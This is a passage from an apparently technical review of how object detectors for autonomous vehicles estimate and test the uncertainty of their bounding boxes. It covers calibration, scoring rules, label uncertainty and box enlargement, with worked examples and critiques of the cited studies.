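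Harakeh and colleagues tested how well a box's uncertainty separates correct detections from incorrect ones, where guessing gives an error of 50%. On driving images from the BDD100K dataset, BayesOD's error was 34%, compared with 44% for the best competing method. In a test on everyday photographs, replacing BayesOD's merging step with non-maximum suppression raised the error from 30% to 43%, so most of the gain came from the merging.

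Like averaging over frames, the formula works fully only if the errors are independent, but these boxes all come from the same network and the same image. If a shadow has shifted every duplicate in the same direction, merging them reduces σ without making the box more accurate.

### One comparison on the same detector

Most papers on these methods use different detectors and datasets, so their results are hard to compare. Feng and colleagues built the methods into one camera-based detector, RetinaNet, and trained every version on BDD100K. The loss in the table is the negative log-likelihood on test images, so lower is better.

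| Method | mAP (%) | Loss for box position | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RetinaNet | 28.62 | – | 22.01 |
| Predicted variance | 28.54 | 15.27 | 14.97 |
| Predicted variance, BayesOD merging | 28.65 | 13.06 | 9.75 |
| Predicted variance, 10 dropout passes | 27.51 | 15.36 | 2.61 |
| Predicted variance, 5 networks | 29.23 | 15.24 | 6.06 |
| Dropout alone | 28.10 | 2,806.52 | 2.45 |
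| Spread of duplicate boxes alone | 26.90 | 2,421.67 | 15.21 |

Dropout alone and the spread of duplicates alone did very badly. Both calculate σ only from the spread of overlapping boxes, which are not independent measurements, so σ can be far too small. Dropout alone also had few boxes per object because it grouped them after non-maximum suppression. A loss of 2,800 corresponds to errors of roughly 37 standard deviations in each of the four box coordinates, although a few boxes with almost no spread could also have produced such an average. The mAP does not show the problem because it doesn't depend on the stated uncertainty.

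Once the detector predicted a variance, adding an ensemble or dropout barely changed the loss. BayesOD merging reduced it, but took about 36 milliseconds per frame. Feng and colleagues concluded that the methods for model uncertainty were not worth their computing time. They suggest that little model uncertainty remained after training on 70,000 images.

This conclusion is too strong for safety purposes, because the loss covers only boxes with an IoU above 0.7. The test therefore excluded badly misplaced boxes, for which a warning would matter most. When the researchers tested the detectors on images from Lyft's dataset, the mAP for cars and people fell from about 41% to 6%, yet the measures of box uncertainty hardly changed. They suspect that the IoU restriction is the reason. The restriction may also make BayesOD look better than it is, because BayesOD shrinks the stated uncertainties,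 which will tend to look too large among boxes selected for their accuracy.

### Adding uncertainty to a finished detector

All the methods above that predict a variance require retraining the detector, which changes its boxes. A developer that has already tested a detector for safety may not want to change it. In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the uncertainty of each box from the already trained network. Their group at Huawei tested the method on the lidar detector CenterPoint with nuScenes data.

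Before the vehicle drives, the software measures how sharply the training loss rises around the trained weights. The more steeply the loss rises when a weight changes, the more precisely the training data determine that weight, because fewer other values would have worked almost as well. The Laplace approximation uses this to build a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on the trained ones, with a covariance matrix Σ_θ. The full matrix would be far too large to store, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it layer by layer. In their main experiment, they do this only for the final part of the network, which outputs the boxes.

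While the vehicle drives, the software has to translate uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about boxes. For small changes the rule is

Σ_box = J Σ_θ Jᵀ,

where the matrix J contains the rate at which each box parameter changes with each weight. The standard way to obtain J is to run a calculation backwards through the network once for every output number. CenterPoint describes a box with nine numbers (the usual seven plus two for velocity) and found an average of 97 boxes per frame, which makes about 876 backward passes. This took 10.6 seconds per frame.

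The new method avoids computing J. It draws ten random changes to the weights from the Gaussian distribution, shrinks them by a factor of ten million, and runs the network with each. For every box, it scales the resulting change back up by the same factor and computes a 9-by-9 covariance matrix from the ten results. The network runs eleven times per frame, regardless of the number of boxes. This took 542 milliseconds, about the same as ten dropout passes (525 milliseconds). Unlike dropout, the method doesn't change the original boxes. Its weight data take up 173 megabytes, five times the size of the detector.

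To test the estimates, Zhang and colleagues used an IoU of 0.4 to separate accurate boxes from inaccurate ones, and marked a box as uncertain if its uncertainty was above average. The method marked 40% of the inaccurate boxes as uncertain, compared with 14% for the calculation with J and 9% for dropout.

A method can also catch more bad boxes by marking more boxes, which seems to explain much of this result. Of the boxes that the new method left unmarked, 92% were accurate, and it correctly classified 62% of all boxes as accurate or inaccurate. These figures imply that it also marked about 36% of the accurate boxes, nearly the same share as for the inaccurate ones. The equivalent figures for dropout imply about 6%. At this threshold, a mark from the new method is very weak evidence that a box is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold and report that their method still caught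 inaccurate boxes better than the other two.

Another reason for caution is that the method approximates the calculation with J, so it should not outperform it by so much. The result also depends heavily on how far the software shrinks the weight changes. With a factor of one thousand instead of ten million, the method marked only 1% of the inaccurate boxes. Zhang and colleagues explain that smaller changes make the approximation more exact. But ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so if the software used it, part of the measured uncertainty could be rounding error.

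Even a perfect version of Zhang and colleagues' method would cover only model uncertainty. They deliberately leave out data uncertainty, which includes much of the uncertainty about where a truck's hidden end is.

### Recolouring the object

Another approach changes the network's input rather than the network itself. In *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sahu, Sural and colleagues (2025) reason that a reliable detector should find a car whatever its colour. Their software detects the objects in a camera image, randomly alters the hue, saturation or brightness of each object but not the background, and runs the detector again. They measure uncertainty as the variance of the confidence score and of the four box coordinates across these runs.

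On 1,484 test images, the variances were larger for false positives than for true positives, by a factor of about 6 for the horizontal position, 11 for the height and 4 for the confidence score. Sahu and colleagues combined the variances into one number and discarded detections above a threshold, which removed 298 of 938 false positives but also 163 of 3,349 true positives. To recover more real objects, they lowered the required confidence from 0.25 to 0.01 and used a slightly looser uncertainty filter to remove the extra false positives. This gave 4,156 true and 908 false positives, which is more true and fewer false positives than the unfiltered detector produced at 0.25.

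The method ran at 5 frames per second with a large version of the YOLOv8 detector, and Sahu and colleagues expect smaller versions to be faster. Its main limit is that it measures only sensitivity to colour. A truck whose front half is behind a building stays half hidden in every recoloured image, so the detector may return the same short box each time, giving a variance close to zero. The experiment supports using the method to tell real objects from false ones, but does not test whether the variance matches the size of the error in a box.

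### What separate bell curves leave out

Chen and colleagues give each box parameter an independent Gaussian, citing computational efficiency. Most probabilistic detectors in Feng and colleagues' survey also treated the parameters as independent. This assumption misplaces the uncertainty when an object is partly hidden.

Consider a truck straight ahead. The lidar measures its rear end precisely, but the detector has to guess its length, with a σ of 1 metre. If the guess is 1 metre too short, the centre of the box is half a metre too close, so the errors in length and centre always go together. A detector with independent Gaussians might correctly output a σ of 1 metre for the length and 0.5 metres for the centre. Each end of the box lies half a length from the centre, so the planner would calculate the same uncertainty for both ends:

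√(0.5² + (1/2)²) ≈ 0.71 metres.

The correct values are close to zero for the visible rear and 1 metre for the hidden front. A planner would keep too much distance when following the truck and leave too little room when crossing in front of it.

A full covariance matrix solves this problem because it records the correlation between the two errors. BayesOD can predict one, but in Harakeh and colleagues' experiment, doing so reduced the error in separating correct from incorrect detections by less than half a percentage point. That test depends on the overall amount of uncertainty and doesn't measure how well the matrix describes the individual edges.

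*Towards Better Performance and More Explainable Uncertainty for 3D Object Detection* (2020) instead assigns uncertainty to the corners of the box, so the far corners can have a larger spread than the near ones. It uses the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The loss for each coordinate is ln(2b) + |y − μ|/b, where b sets the width. This loss penalises large errors less than the Gaussian loss does. For an error of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, it is about 5.1, compared with 11.1 for the Gaussian.

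Both distributions are symmetric, but the uncertainty about a partly hidden object usually isn't. If 4 metres of a van are in view, it can't be shorter than 4 metres, though it might be much longer. A Gaussian with a mean of 5 metres and a σ of 1 metre still assigns a 16% probability to lengths below 4 metres.

The sensor data may also fit two quite different possibilities. A pair of rear doors could belong to a 6-metre van or a 12-metre truck. If both are equally likely, the Gaussian with the lowest average loss has a mean of 9 metres and a σ of 3 metres, so it peaks at a length that neither vehicle has. Heading causes a similar problem, because a detector may not be able to tell the front of a distant car from its back. Both headings give a box that covers the same ground, but a detector that averages 0 and 180 degrees would place the car sideways across the lane.

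Every object has only one correct box, which is how Choi and colleagues justified their single Gaussian. But the distribution is supposed to describe what the detector can infer from the image, and the image may fit two boxes. *Deep Mixture Density Network for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019) makes this argument for partly hidden objects and predicts several Gaussians per object, each with its own box. However, its final output is the average of the whole distribution, which would again be 9 metres in the example of the rear doors. A planner would have to receive all the Gaussians to benefit from them.

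### The space outside the boxes

A distribution over a box describes an object that the detector has already found. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and no distribution, so the planner receives nothing for that location. Yet planning depends mainly on whether the space the vehicle would drive into is free.

Multiplying scores for individual points in the image doesn't solve this. Segmentation networks, for example, assign every pixel a probability of being road. If a region has 1,000 pixels, each with a 99.9% probability of being road, the product is only 37%. The calculation treats the pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface.

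Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, designed a camera detector that assigns a probability to the whole region. For every location in the image, their network predicts an intensity λ, the expected number of object centres per unit of area. Adding up the intensity over a region A gives the expected number of centres inside it. Under a Poisson process, a standard model for randomly scattered points, the probability that the region contains no centre is

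P(no centre in A) = exp(−∫_A λ).

If the expected number is 0.05, the region is free of centres with a probability of 95%.

The training loss for λ is the intensity summed over the whole image, minus the logarithm of the intensity at each annotated centre. The first term lowers the intensity everywhere, and the second raises it where there are objects, so training on empty areas directly affects the probability that the detector assigns to them.

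A region that contains no object centres is not necessarily free, because the tail of a truck can reach into it. The detector therefore also predicts the width and height of a box at each possible centre, and calculates how likely that box is to overlap the region. Suppose a region is 100 pixels wide and a possible object centre lies 120 pixels to the side of the region's middle. The object must be at least 2 · 120 − 100 = 140 pixels wide to reach the region. If the detector predicts a width of 130 pixels, with a Laplace distribution of scale b = 20 pixels, the probability that the object is wide enough is 30%. If the expected number of objects at that location is 0.9 and they are tall enough to reach the region, the expected number of intruding objects is 0.27, and the region is free with a probability of exp(−0.27), or 76%.

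Riedlinger and colleagues placed 50 random rectangles on each of 500 street images from German cities and compared the predicted probabilities that the rectangles were free with how often they actually were. For rectangles of 1,000 pixels, the average gap was 0.003 when "free" meant that the region contained no object centre. A segmentation network with the same architecture had a gap of 0.22, but its task was harder because it had to predict whether every pixel in the region was road.

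On the question that matters for driving, whether any box overlaps the region, the gap was between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the architecture. This is far better than the gap of 0.99 for two conventional detectors whose scores the researchers multiplied in the same way as the pixel probabilities, but no better than the best segmentation network's gap of 0.06 on its own task.

The detector is also less accurate, with an mAP of 49% to 55%, compared with 59% for the conventional detector Faster R-CNN. One version ran at 16 frames per second, about half the speed of a comparable Faster R-CNN, while a larger version was almost as fast as the Faster R-CNN comparable to it.

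Other limits concern its use in a vehicle. The regions are areas of the camera image, so a planner would still have to convert them into metres of road. A region containing a fallen branch can count as free because the network learns only from annotated road users. The detector also uses the same value of b for every object, its average error in size, so it assigns a half-hidden bus the same uncertainty about its width in pixels as a car in full view.

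## Testing whether the stated uncertainty is right

Suppose a detector gives the rear edge of a truck's box a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the edge turns out to be 50 centimetres off. Even with a correct standard deviation, an error that large would occur about once in 80 boxes, so one such error doesn't prove the stated uncertainty wrong. A tester has to compare stated uncertainties with errors over many boxes. The errors are also somewhat uncertain, because testers measure them against annotated boxes, and annotators partly guess where the hidden end of a truck is.

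### Counting the edges inside their intervals

A detector is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches its observed error. The simplest test uses intervals. In a Gaussian distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so a σ of 20 centimetres gives a 90% interval that extends 33 centimetres to either side of the predicted edge. The tester computes such an interval for each of 1,000 edges and counts how many of the annotated edges fall inside. For a calibrated detector, the count should be about 900. Chance typically shifts it by about 10, so a count of 890 is consistent with calibration. A count of 750 would mean that the detector is overconfident, and 980 that it is underconfident.

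The coverage has to be right at every level, not just at 90%. A calibration plot shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis, and for a calibrated detector the points lie on the diagonal. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, drew these plots for a lidar detector that predicts a variance for each box parameter, using cars from KITTI. The gap between stated and observed probabilities averaged 14 and 18 percentage points for the two coordinates of a car's position, 19 for its length and 29 for its width. After the 65th pass through the training data, the boxes kept getting more accurate while the calibration tended to get worse.

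Developers can correct much of this afterwards with held-out data. Temperature scaling, which divides all variances of a box parameter by one constant, reduced the average gap across all outputs from 16 points to 6. Isotonic regression, which learns a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed ones, reduced it to 1 point, but the corrected distribution is no longer Gaussian and so is harder to use in common trackers. Feng and colleagues also warn that both methods correct the dataset as a whole and don't guarantee a better estimate for each detection.

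### Right on average, wrong for distant objects

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 edges belong to nearby cars, with a typical error of 20 centimetres, and 200 belong to distant or half-hidden ones, with a typical error of 80 centimetres. A detector that gives every edge the same interval, 56.5 centimetres to either side, covers about 796 of the nearby edges and 104 of the others. The total is 900, so the detector passes the test even though its "90%" intervals contain only 52% of the edges of distant or half-hidden cars.

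A better detector would use 33 centimetres for the nearby edges and 1.32 metres for the others. It would cover 90% of each group, and its intervals would be slightly narrower on average (1.06 metres wide instead of 1.13). Statisticians call this narrowness sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that a forecaster should make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Unlike calibration, sharpness depends only on the forecasts and not on the outcomes, so a detector can always become sharper by understating its uncertainty.

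A tester can expose the weaker detector by repeating the count for each distance, degree of occlusion and class, but the groups soon become small. With 20 half-hidden trailers, a calibrated detector should cover 18 edges, but 16 would not be surprising. Repeated frames of the same trailer add little information because their errors are largely the same.

*Query2Uncertainty* extends nuScenes with an uncertainty benchmark that scores each class separately and averages the results to account for rare classes. Its main measure for boxes is the miscalibration area, the average gap between stated and observed coverage over all levels from 0 to 100%. A perfectly calibrated detector scores 0%, and one whose intervals never contain the annotated value scores 50%. The table shows results for a camera detector.

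| Source of the uncertainty | Position (%) | Size (%) | Heading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six networks (ensemble) | 28.9 | 38.1 | 27.3 |
| Predicted variance | 4.4 | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Predicted variance, one correction for all classes | 4.0 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Predicted variance, one correction per class | 1.7 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| The same, on corrupted sensor data | 3.8 | 4.2 | 10.3 |

The single correction made the size estimates slightly worse, because classes differ in how far off their variances are. Differences in object size cause a similar problem within a class. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* uses a form of isotonic regression that first divides errors and uncertainties by the width and height of the box, so that large objects don't dominate the correction.

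How well corrections work also depends on conditions. On artificially corrupted recordings, the miscalibration for position and size roughly doubled. *Query2Uncertainty* therefore proposes widening the distribution when an object's features look unlike those in the training data. This reduced the position miscalibration only slightly for the camera detector, from 3.8% to 3.5%, and from 5.3% to 4.0% for a lidar detector. A change of city increased miscalibration more. When the researchers trained and corrected the camera detector on data from Boston and tested it in Singapore, miscalibration was 8.4% for position and 7.4% for size even with the new method, although this detector also had less training data.

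Two features of the benchmark limit what it can show about safety. It checks only boxes whose centres lie within 2 metres of the annotated centres, so it leaves out the largest position errors. It also ignores the direction of the error. If 100 of 1,000 edges fell outside their intervals, the score would be the same whether all 100 were closer to the ego vehicle than the interval allowed or all were farther away.

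Recalibrating a detector for one task may also leave it poorly calibrated for a similar one. Riedlinger and colleagues recalibrated two conventional detectors to estimate the probability that a rectangle of 1,000 pixels is free, which cut the average calibration gap from 0.99 to 0.002. For rectangles of other sizes, the gap was roughly as large as before recalibration.

### Scoring the whole distribution

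A detector can do well on calibration at the expense of sharpness, or the reverse. A scoring rule combines the two into one number, computed from the predicted distribution and the true value, and here a lower score is better. A rule is proper if no predicted distribution has a lower expected score than the distribution the true values come from, so overstating or understating the uncertainty does not improve the expected score. The share of edges inside the predicted intervals is not a proper score, because a detector could maximize it by predicting extremely wide intervals.

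The negative log-likelihood, which many detectors use as their training loss, is a proper rule. So is the energy score,

ES = E‖Z − z‖ − ½ E‖Z − Z′‖,

where z is the true box and Z and Z′ are two random draws from the predicted distribution. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the true box. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which offsets the spread that a correct distribution is bound to have. The log-likelihood uses only the probability density at the true value, while the energy score also gives credit for probability close to it.

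The two rules penalise different mistakes. The table shows their values for a single edge that is 0.5 metres off.

| Stated σ | Log-likelihood loss | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 1,246 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 m | 11.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 m | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 2 m | 1.64 | 0.52 |

Unlike the log-likelihood loss, the energy score is worst for the σ of 2 metres. It barely distinguishes a σ of 10 centimetres from one of 1 centimetre, because it can't exceed the error when σ is close to zero. That difference matters little to a planner that relies on σ to keep its distance, because both values leave almost the whole half metre uncovered.

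Another proper scoring rule, the interval score, suits planners that use only an interval. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. An interval 1 metre wide that misses the true edge by 20 centimetres scores 1 + 20 · 0.2 = 5.

### Training with each rule

In *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, Harakeh and Waslander (2021) compared the rules both as training losses and as test scores. They added variance outputs to three camera detectors and trained three versions of each, one with the log-likelihood loss, one with the energy score and one with direct moment matching, which pulls the stated covariance towards the squared error of each training example. They trained all nine networks on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and tested them on COCO's 5,000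 validation images, distorted copies of those images, and 9,351 images of the same kinds of object from another collection.

| Detector | Training loss | mAP (%) | Calibration error for boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Log-likelihood | 37.10 | 0.051 |
| DETR | Energy score | 39.96 | 0.007 |
| RetinaNet | Log-likelihood | 35.11 | 0.024 |
| RetinaNet | Energy score | 36.02 | 0.006 |
| Faster R-CNN | Log-likelihood | 37.14 | 0.005 |
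| Faster R-CNN | Energy score | 37.32 | 0.005 |

The energy score helped DETR most and Faster R-CNN hardly at all. Harakeh and Waslander trace this to the boxes each detector learns from. DETR's training includes many candidate boxes that barely overlap the object. Their large errors push σ up, and σ stays high even for accurate boxes because the log-likelihood loss penalises a large σ only mildly. Faster R-CNN learns mostly from candidates with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9, so it has few large errors.

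But this selection has a drawback. Below an IoU of 0.5, the stated uncertainty of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet fell as boxes got worse. Some badly misplaced boxes therefore had lower uncertainty than moderately good ones, probably because the training included so few bad boxes. DETR's uncertainty rose steadily with the error.

Harakeh and Waslander recommend training with the energy score. But for misplaced boxes (IoU between 0.1 and 0.5), the DETR version trained with the log-likelihood loss did better on both scoring rules, because its large σ matched the large errors. Harakeh and Waslander prioritize the accurate boxes because there were about 25,000 of them, compared with about 10,000 misplaced ones. This is a weak reason in collision avoidance, where the misplaced boxes are the ones that leave much of an object uncovered.

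Their advice to test with both rules, and to score accurate and misplaced boxes separately, is more convincing. The results for networks trained with direct moment matching show why a single rule isn't enough. These networks output the smallest uncertainties and got about the same energy score as the networks trained on that score, but their log-likelihood loss was much higher.

### Scoring each pixel

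Probability-based Detection Quality (PDQ), which Hall and colleagues introduced for camera images, scores the location and the class of an object together. Instead of four edges, it compares pixels:

1. The detector outputs a Gaussian distribution for the top-left corner of the box and another for the bottom-right corner. From these, the evaluator calculates the probability P that each pixel lies inside the box.
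2. The foreground loss is the average of −ln P over the pixels that belong to the object.
3. The background loss is the sum of −ln(1 − P) over pixels outside the true box, divided by the number of pixels in the object.
4. The spatial quality is e raised to minus the sum of the two losses, so it lies between 0 and 1.
5. The label quality is the probability that the detector gave to the correct class. The score for the pair is the geometric mean of the two qualities.
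6. An algorithm matches detections to objects so that the total score is as high as possible. PDQ is this total divided by the number of matched pairs, missed objects and false detections.

Suppose a box omits the last 10% of a truck's pixels. An ordinary detector outputs no uncertainty, so Hall and colleagues assign pixels outside its box a probability of 10⁻¹⁴. Each omitted pixel then contributes a loss of 32, which makes the foreground loss 3.2 and the spatial quality at most 0.04. If the detector had assigned those pixels a probability of 50%, the foreground loss would be 0.07. The spatial quality would be 0.87 even if the detector also assigned 50% to an equally large strip beyond the truck.

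On COCO, ordinary detectors had spatial qualities between 5% and 18%. Hall and colleagues then modified the most accurate one, a version of Faster R-CNN, to calculate a spread from the duplicate boxes that non-maximum suppression would have deleted. Its spatial quality rose from 17.6% to 45.0% and its PDQ from 11.9% to 28.4%, although its mAP fell slightly, from 37.4% to 35.5%. The spread of duplicates was also one of the two methods that scored very badly on log-likelihood in the earlier RetinaNet comparison. That comparison used a different detector and dataset, but it suggests that a detector can improve greatly on PDQ and still be severely overconfident.

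PDQ also penalises false detections, which have little effect on mAP. When the evaluators lowered the original detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.05, false detections rose from about 20,000 to 130,000. mAP increased to 39.0%, while PDQ fell to 4.4%.

Harakeh and Waslander showed that PDQ's spatial quality is not a proper score. They made three predictions for one true box, all with the same stated variance.

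| Predicted box | Log-likelihood loss | Energy score | Spatial quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels too small on every side | 20.49 | 23.10 | 51.88 |
| 15 pixels too large on every side | 20.49 | 23.10 | 45.98 |
| 14 pixels too large on every side | 19.33 | 21.21 | 50.02 |

PDQ gives the box that is too small a higher score, even when compared with a box that is too large but has a smaller error. One reason is that the strip around the outside of a rectangle has more pixels than a strip of the same width just inside it, and PDQ divides both losses by the same number. A planner that treats the space outside the box as free needs the opposite ranking. The proper rules give the first two boxes identical scores, so the direction of the error needs a separate measure.

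Contestants in a 2019 challenge exposed another flaw in PDQ when they raised their scores by replacing their class probabilities with complete certainty about the most likely class.

### From separate tests to a self-aware detector

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, criticised earlier tests for measuring the calibration of confidence scores without considering both the class and the fit of the box. Their Self-Aware Object Detection task required a detector to find objects accurately, give calibrated confidence scores, cope with changed conditions and reject images too unlike its training data. Slides by Dokania, Oksuz and Joy show these results combined in a single score, Detection Awareness Quality.

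*Query2Uncertainty* now includes one measure from this work, the localisation-aware calibration error, in its benchmark. Suppose a detector gives ten boxes a confidence of 0.9, and nine of them match a real object. The calibration is perfect by the usual measure, but the localisation-aware version also takes into account the quality of the nine matches. In the nuScenes form, a match has a quality of 0.75 when its centre is off by half a metre, and quality falls to zero at 2 metres. If all nine boxes are half a metre off, the average quality of the ten is 0.675, which is 0.225 below the stated confidence.

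In the 2026 results for the camera detector, class-wise isotonic regression reduced the usual calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0%, but the localisation-aware error only from 27.2% to 22.9%. The recalibrated confidence scores would still badly mislead a planner that used them as a guide to position. The nuScenes form also ignores box size, since it depends only on the distance between centres.

A more basic weakness of calibration errors for confidence scores is that they ignore missed objects. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) points out that a developer who chooses the confidence threshold with the lowest calibration error will end up near 1.0, where the detector discards almost every detection and the few left are nearly all correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the same weakness for the localisation-aware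 error.

Better tests have changed which methods look good. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues re-examined detectors with calibration built into their training in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that, under their protocol, ordinary isotonic regression gave a calibration error more than 7 points lower on COCO than Cal-DETR, one of these detectors.

### When the true box is partly a guess

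All these tests treat the annotated box as the truth, although annotators have to estimate the position of any side that no lidar point landed on. In *Inferring Spatial Uncertainty in Object Detection*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) used the points inside such a box to calculate how uncertain it is.

Their model treats each lidar point as a nearby spot on the surface of a box, plus Gaussian noise. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the boxes that could have produced the observed points. The model assumes that the annotator chose the right class, that the points belong to the object, and that annotated boxes are correct on average. It therefore estimates only the spread around the annotated box.

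Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three points on a car seen from above. One is in the middle of the visible end, one is at the corner, and one is halfway along the visible side. The noise has a σ of 0.2 metres. Two points lie on the visible end, so its position has a σ of 0.2/√2, or 0.14 metres. The model treats the point halfway along the side as a measurement of the car's centre, with a σ of 0.2 metres. The hidden end is as far behind the centre as the visible end is in front of it, which gives it a σ of

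√(4 · 0.2² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.42 metres.

Wang and colleagues and the longer version by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020), *Labels Are Not Perfect*, both give an uncertainty of 0.09 metres for the visible edges. For the hidden edges, the first gives 0.43 metres and the second 0.30. In every version, the hidden edges are about three times as uncertain as the visible ones or more.

The calculation also shows that some of the model's certainty about the hidden end of a car comes from the label it is supposed to check. A laser hit on the side of the car doesn't show where the middle is. The point counts as "halfway along" only because the annotator drew the box that way.

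The full model allows each point to come from any of the three nearest surface spots and also estimates the heading. Feng and colleagues applied it to about 30,000 cars and vans in KITTI and more than 150,000 vehicles in Waymo's public dataset. The estimated noise, which includes the difference between the shape of a car and a box, was 0.2 metres in KITTI and 0.3 metres in Waymo's data. As expected, uncertainty grew from a vehicle's nearest corner to its farthest, increased with the vehicle's distance and decreased with the number of points. The model's settings made little difference for cars with many points and mattered most for cars with few, where the estimate is also most needed.

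### Comparing a prediction with an uncertain label

The Jaccard IoU (JIoU) extends the IoU to uncertain boxes. The model first converts the possible boxes into a density p over the ground, which is high where almost every possible box lies and low where only some do. For two such densities,

JIoU = ∫ du / ∫ max(p₁(v)/p₁(u), p₂(v)/p₂(u)) dv,

where u runs over the ground that both densities cover and v over all the ground that either covers. If both boxes are certain, their densities are uniform and the JIoU equals the ordinary IoU.

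In the earlier example, a pair of rear doors could equally well belong to a 6-metre van or a 12-metre truck, so the label's density is three times as high over the first 6 metres as over the rest. A predicted box of 6 metres has a JIoU of 6/8, or 0.75, and one of 12 metres has a JIoU of 6/12 + 6/24, which is also 0.75. An ordinary IoU would give 1 to the box that matched the length the annotator had chosen and 0.5 to the other.

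This is fairer to the detector, but not necessarily safer. A car crossing in front of the vehicle needs the 12-metre box, but the JIoU doesn't favour it. In experiments with predicted boxes half the correct size, Feng and colleagues found that the JIoU was highest when the box lay on the part of the car with lidar points. The JIoU only lightly penalises a detector for leaving out the hidden part.

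Feng and colleagues used the JIoU to compare six lidar detectors on KITTI. The ranking was the same as with the IoU, except that PointRCNN overtook STD for first place. They also divided each detection's JIoU by the score that the annotated box achieves against its uncertain label. With this ratio, PointRCNN's average precision rose from 71.9% to 82.1%. Some of the detector error measured by the IoU may therefore be uncertainty in the labels, although how much depends on the model's noise settings.

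Unlike the IoU, the JIoU also depends on the detector's own uncertainty. Two probabilistic detectors matched more objects when the evaluators included the detectors' stated uncertainty. The improvement was larger for the detector that predicts uncertainty at each corner than for the one that predicts it for the centre, size and heading.

### Training with uncertain labels

If researchers know how uncertain a label is, they can also use this in training. The ordinary log-likelihood loss treats the label as exact, so the best σ for a training example equals the size of the error. Feng and colleagues replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the uncertain label and the prediction. For Gaussians, the best predicted variance is then

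σ² = σ_label² + (error)².

Even if the prediction matches the label exactly, the detector learns to state at least the label's own uncertainty.

On KITTI cars, the new loss raised average precision from 88.6% to 92.2% for easy objects, from 80.4% to 82.0% for moderate ones and from 78.7% to 79.2% for hard ones. The gain was smallest for hard objects, whose labels are the least certain. Two simpler methods did slightly better on these objects. One based the label's variance on the number of lidar points (79.4%), and the other gave every label the same small variance (79.5%). A fixed variance that was far too large cut average precision on easy objects to 15%.

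These scores are computed with ordinary IoU, which again treats the labels as exact. They show that the boxes came closer to the annotations, but they don't show whether the stated uncertainties became more accurate.

### What exact labels do to a score

Errors in labels can make a well-calibrated detector look overconfident. Suppose the true σ of a detector's error at a hidden edge is 0.2 metres, and its stated σ is also 0.2 metres. If the label has an independent error with a σ of 0.3 metres, the difference between prediction and label has a σ of 0.36 metres. The detector's 90% intervals would then contain only about 64% of the annotated edges. A developer who recalibrated the detector on these labels would make its intervals nearly twice as wide as necessary. The effect would be much smaller for edges in full view, where labels are more accurate.

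The opposite case is more dangerous. A detector learns from the same kind of annotations that testers use to assess it. If annotators draw every half-hidden van 6 metres long, the detector can learn to predict that length with a small σ. Its predictions then match the labels, so it scores well on calibration, the energy score and PDQ, even if some of the vans are 7 metres long. The label model would not detect this error either, because it assumes annotators are right on average.

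Testers can reduce the problem by scoring visible and hidden edges separately. To measure the bias, they need objects whose dimensions they know from another source. Feng and colleagues suggest having several people annotate such objects, which would reveal how far typical labels are from the truth. A manufacturer could do this by measuring parked vans and trucks with a tape, then driving its test vehicles past them.

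## Enlarging boxes by a fixed factor

A developer who knows how far a detector's boxes fall short can compensate without retraining the detector, by having the software enlarge every box before the planner receives it. The developer can choose the enlargement factor using data or a worst-case calculation.

### A factor measured on training images

Cheng and colleagues set the enlargement for pedestrians in camera images by comparing the trained detector's boxes on the training images with the true boxes. If a predicted box doesn't enclose the true one, they calculate how much its width and height would have to grow. In their illustration, one box must be 1.9 times as wide, another must be 1.8 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, and a third needs no change. The software stores the largest value for each dimension, 1.9 and 1.2. In operation, a post-processor that runs after non-maximum suppression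 multiplies the width and height of every box by these two numbers.

Every box then covers 2.28 times its original area, including boxes that were already correct. On the training images, the enlarged boxes enclose all the true boxes by construction. In their formal safety argument, Cheng and colleagues assume that the detector behaves on the road exactly as it did on the training images, a condition they call extremely strong. This assumption is probably too optimistic, because networks usually fit their training images better than new ones. Measuring the factor on images that the detector has never processed would be safer.

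### The worst case for a given IoU

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, derive a factor that doesn't depend on a sample of images. They assume that the predicted box P and the true box G are upright rectangles in the image, and that their IoU is at least α. If the software keeps the centre of P and multiplies its width and height by

k = (2 − α) / α,

the enlarged box always contains G. The proof has four steps:

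1. The intersection I of two upright rectangles is also an upright rectangle. The IoU is the area of I divided by the area of the union, and the union is at least as large as G. So I fills at least a share α of G.
2. Suppose G is r times as wide as I and s times as high. Then r · s is at most 1/α. Since I lies inside G, neither r nor s is below 1, so neither can exceed 1/α.
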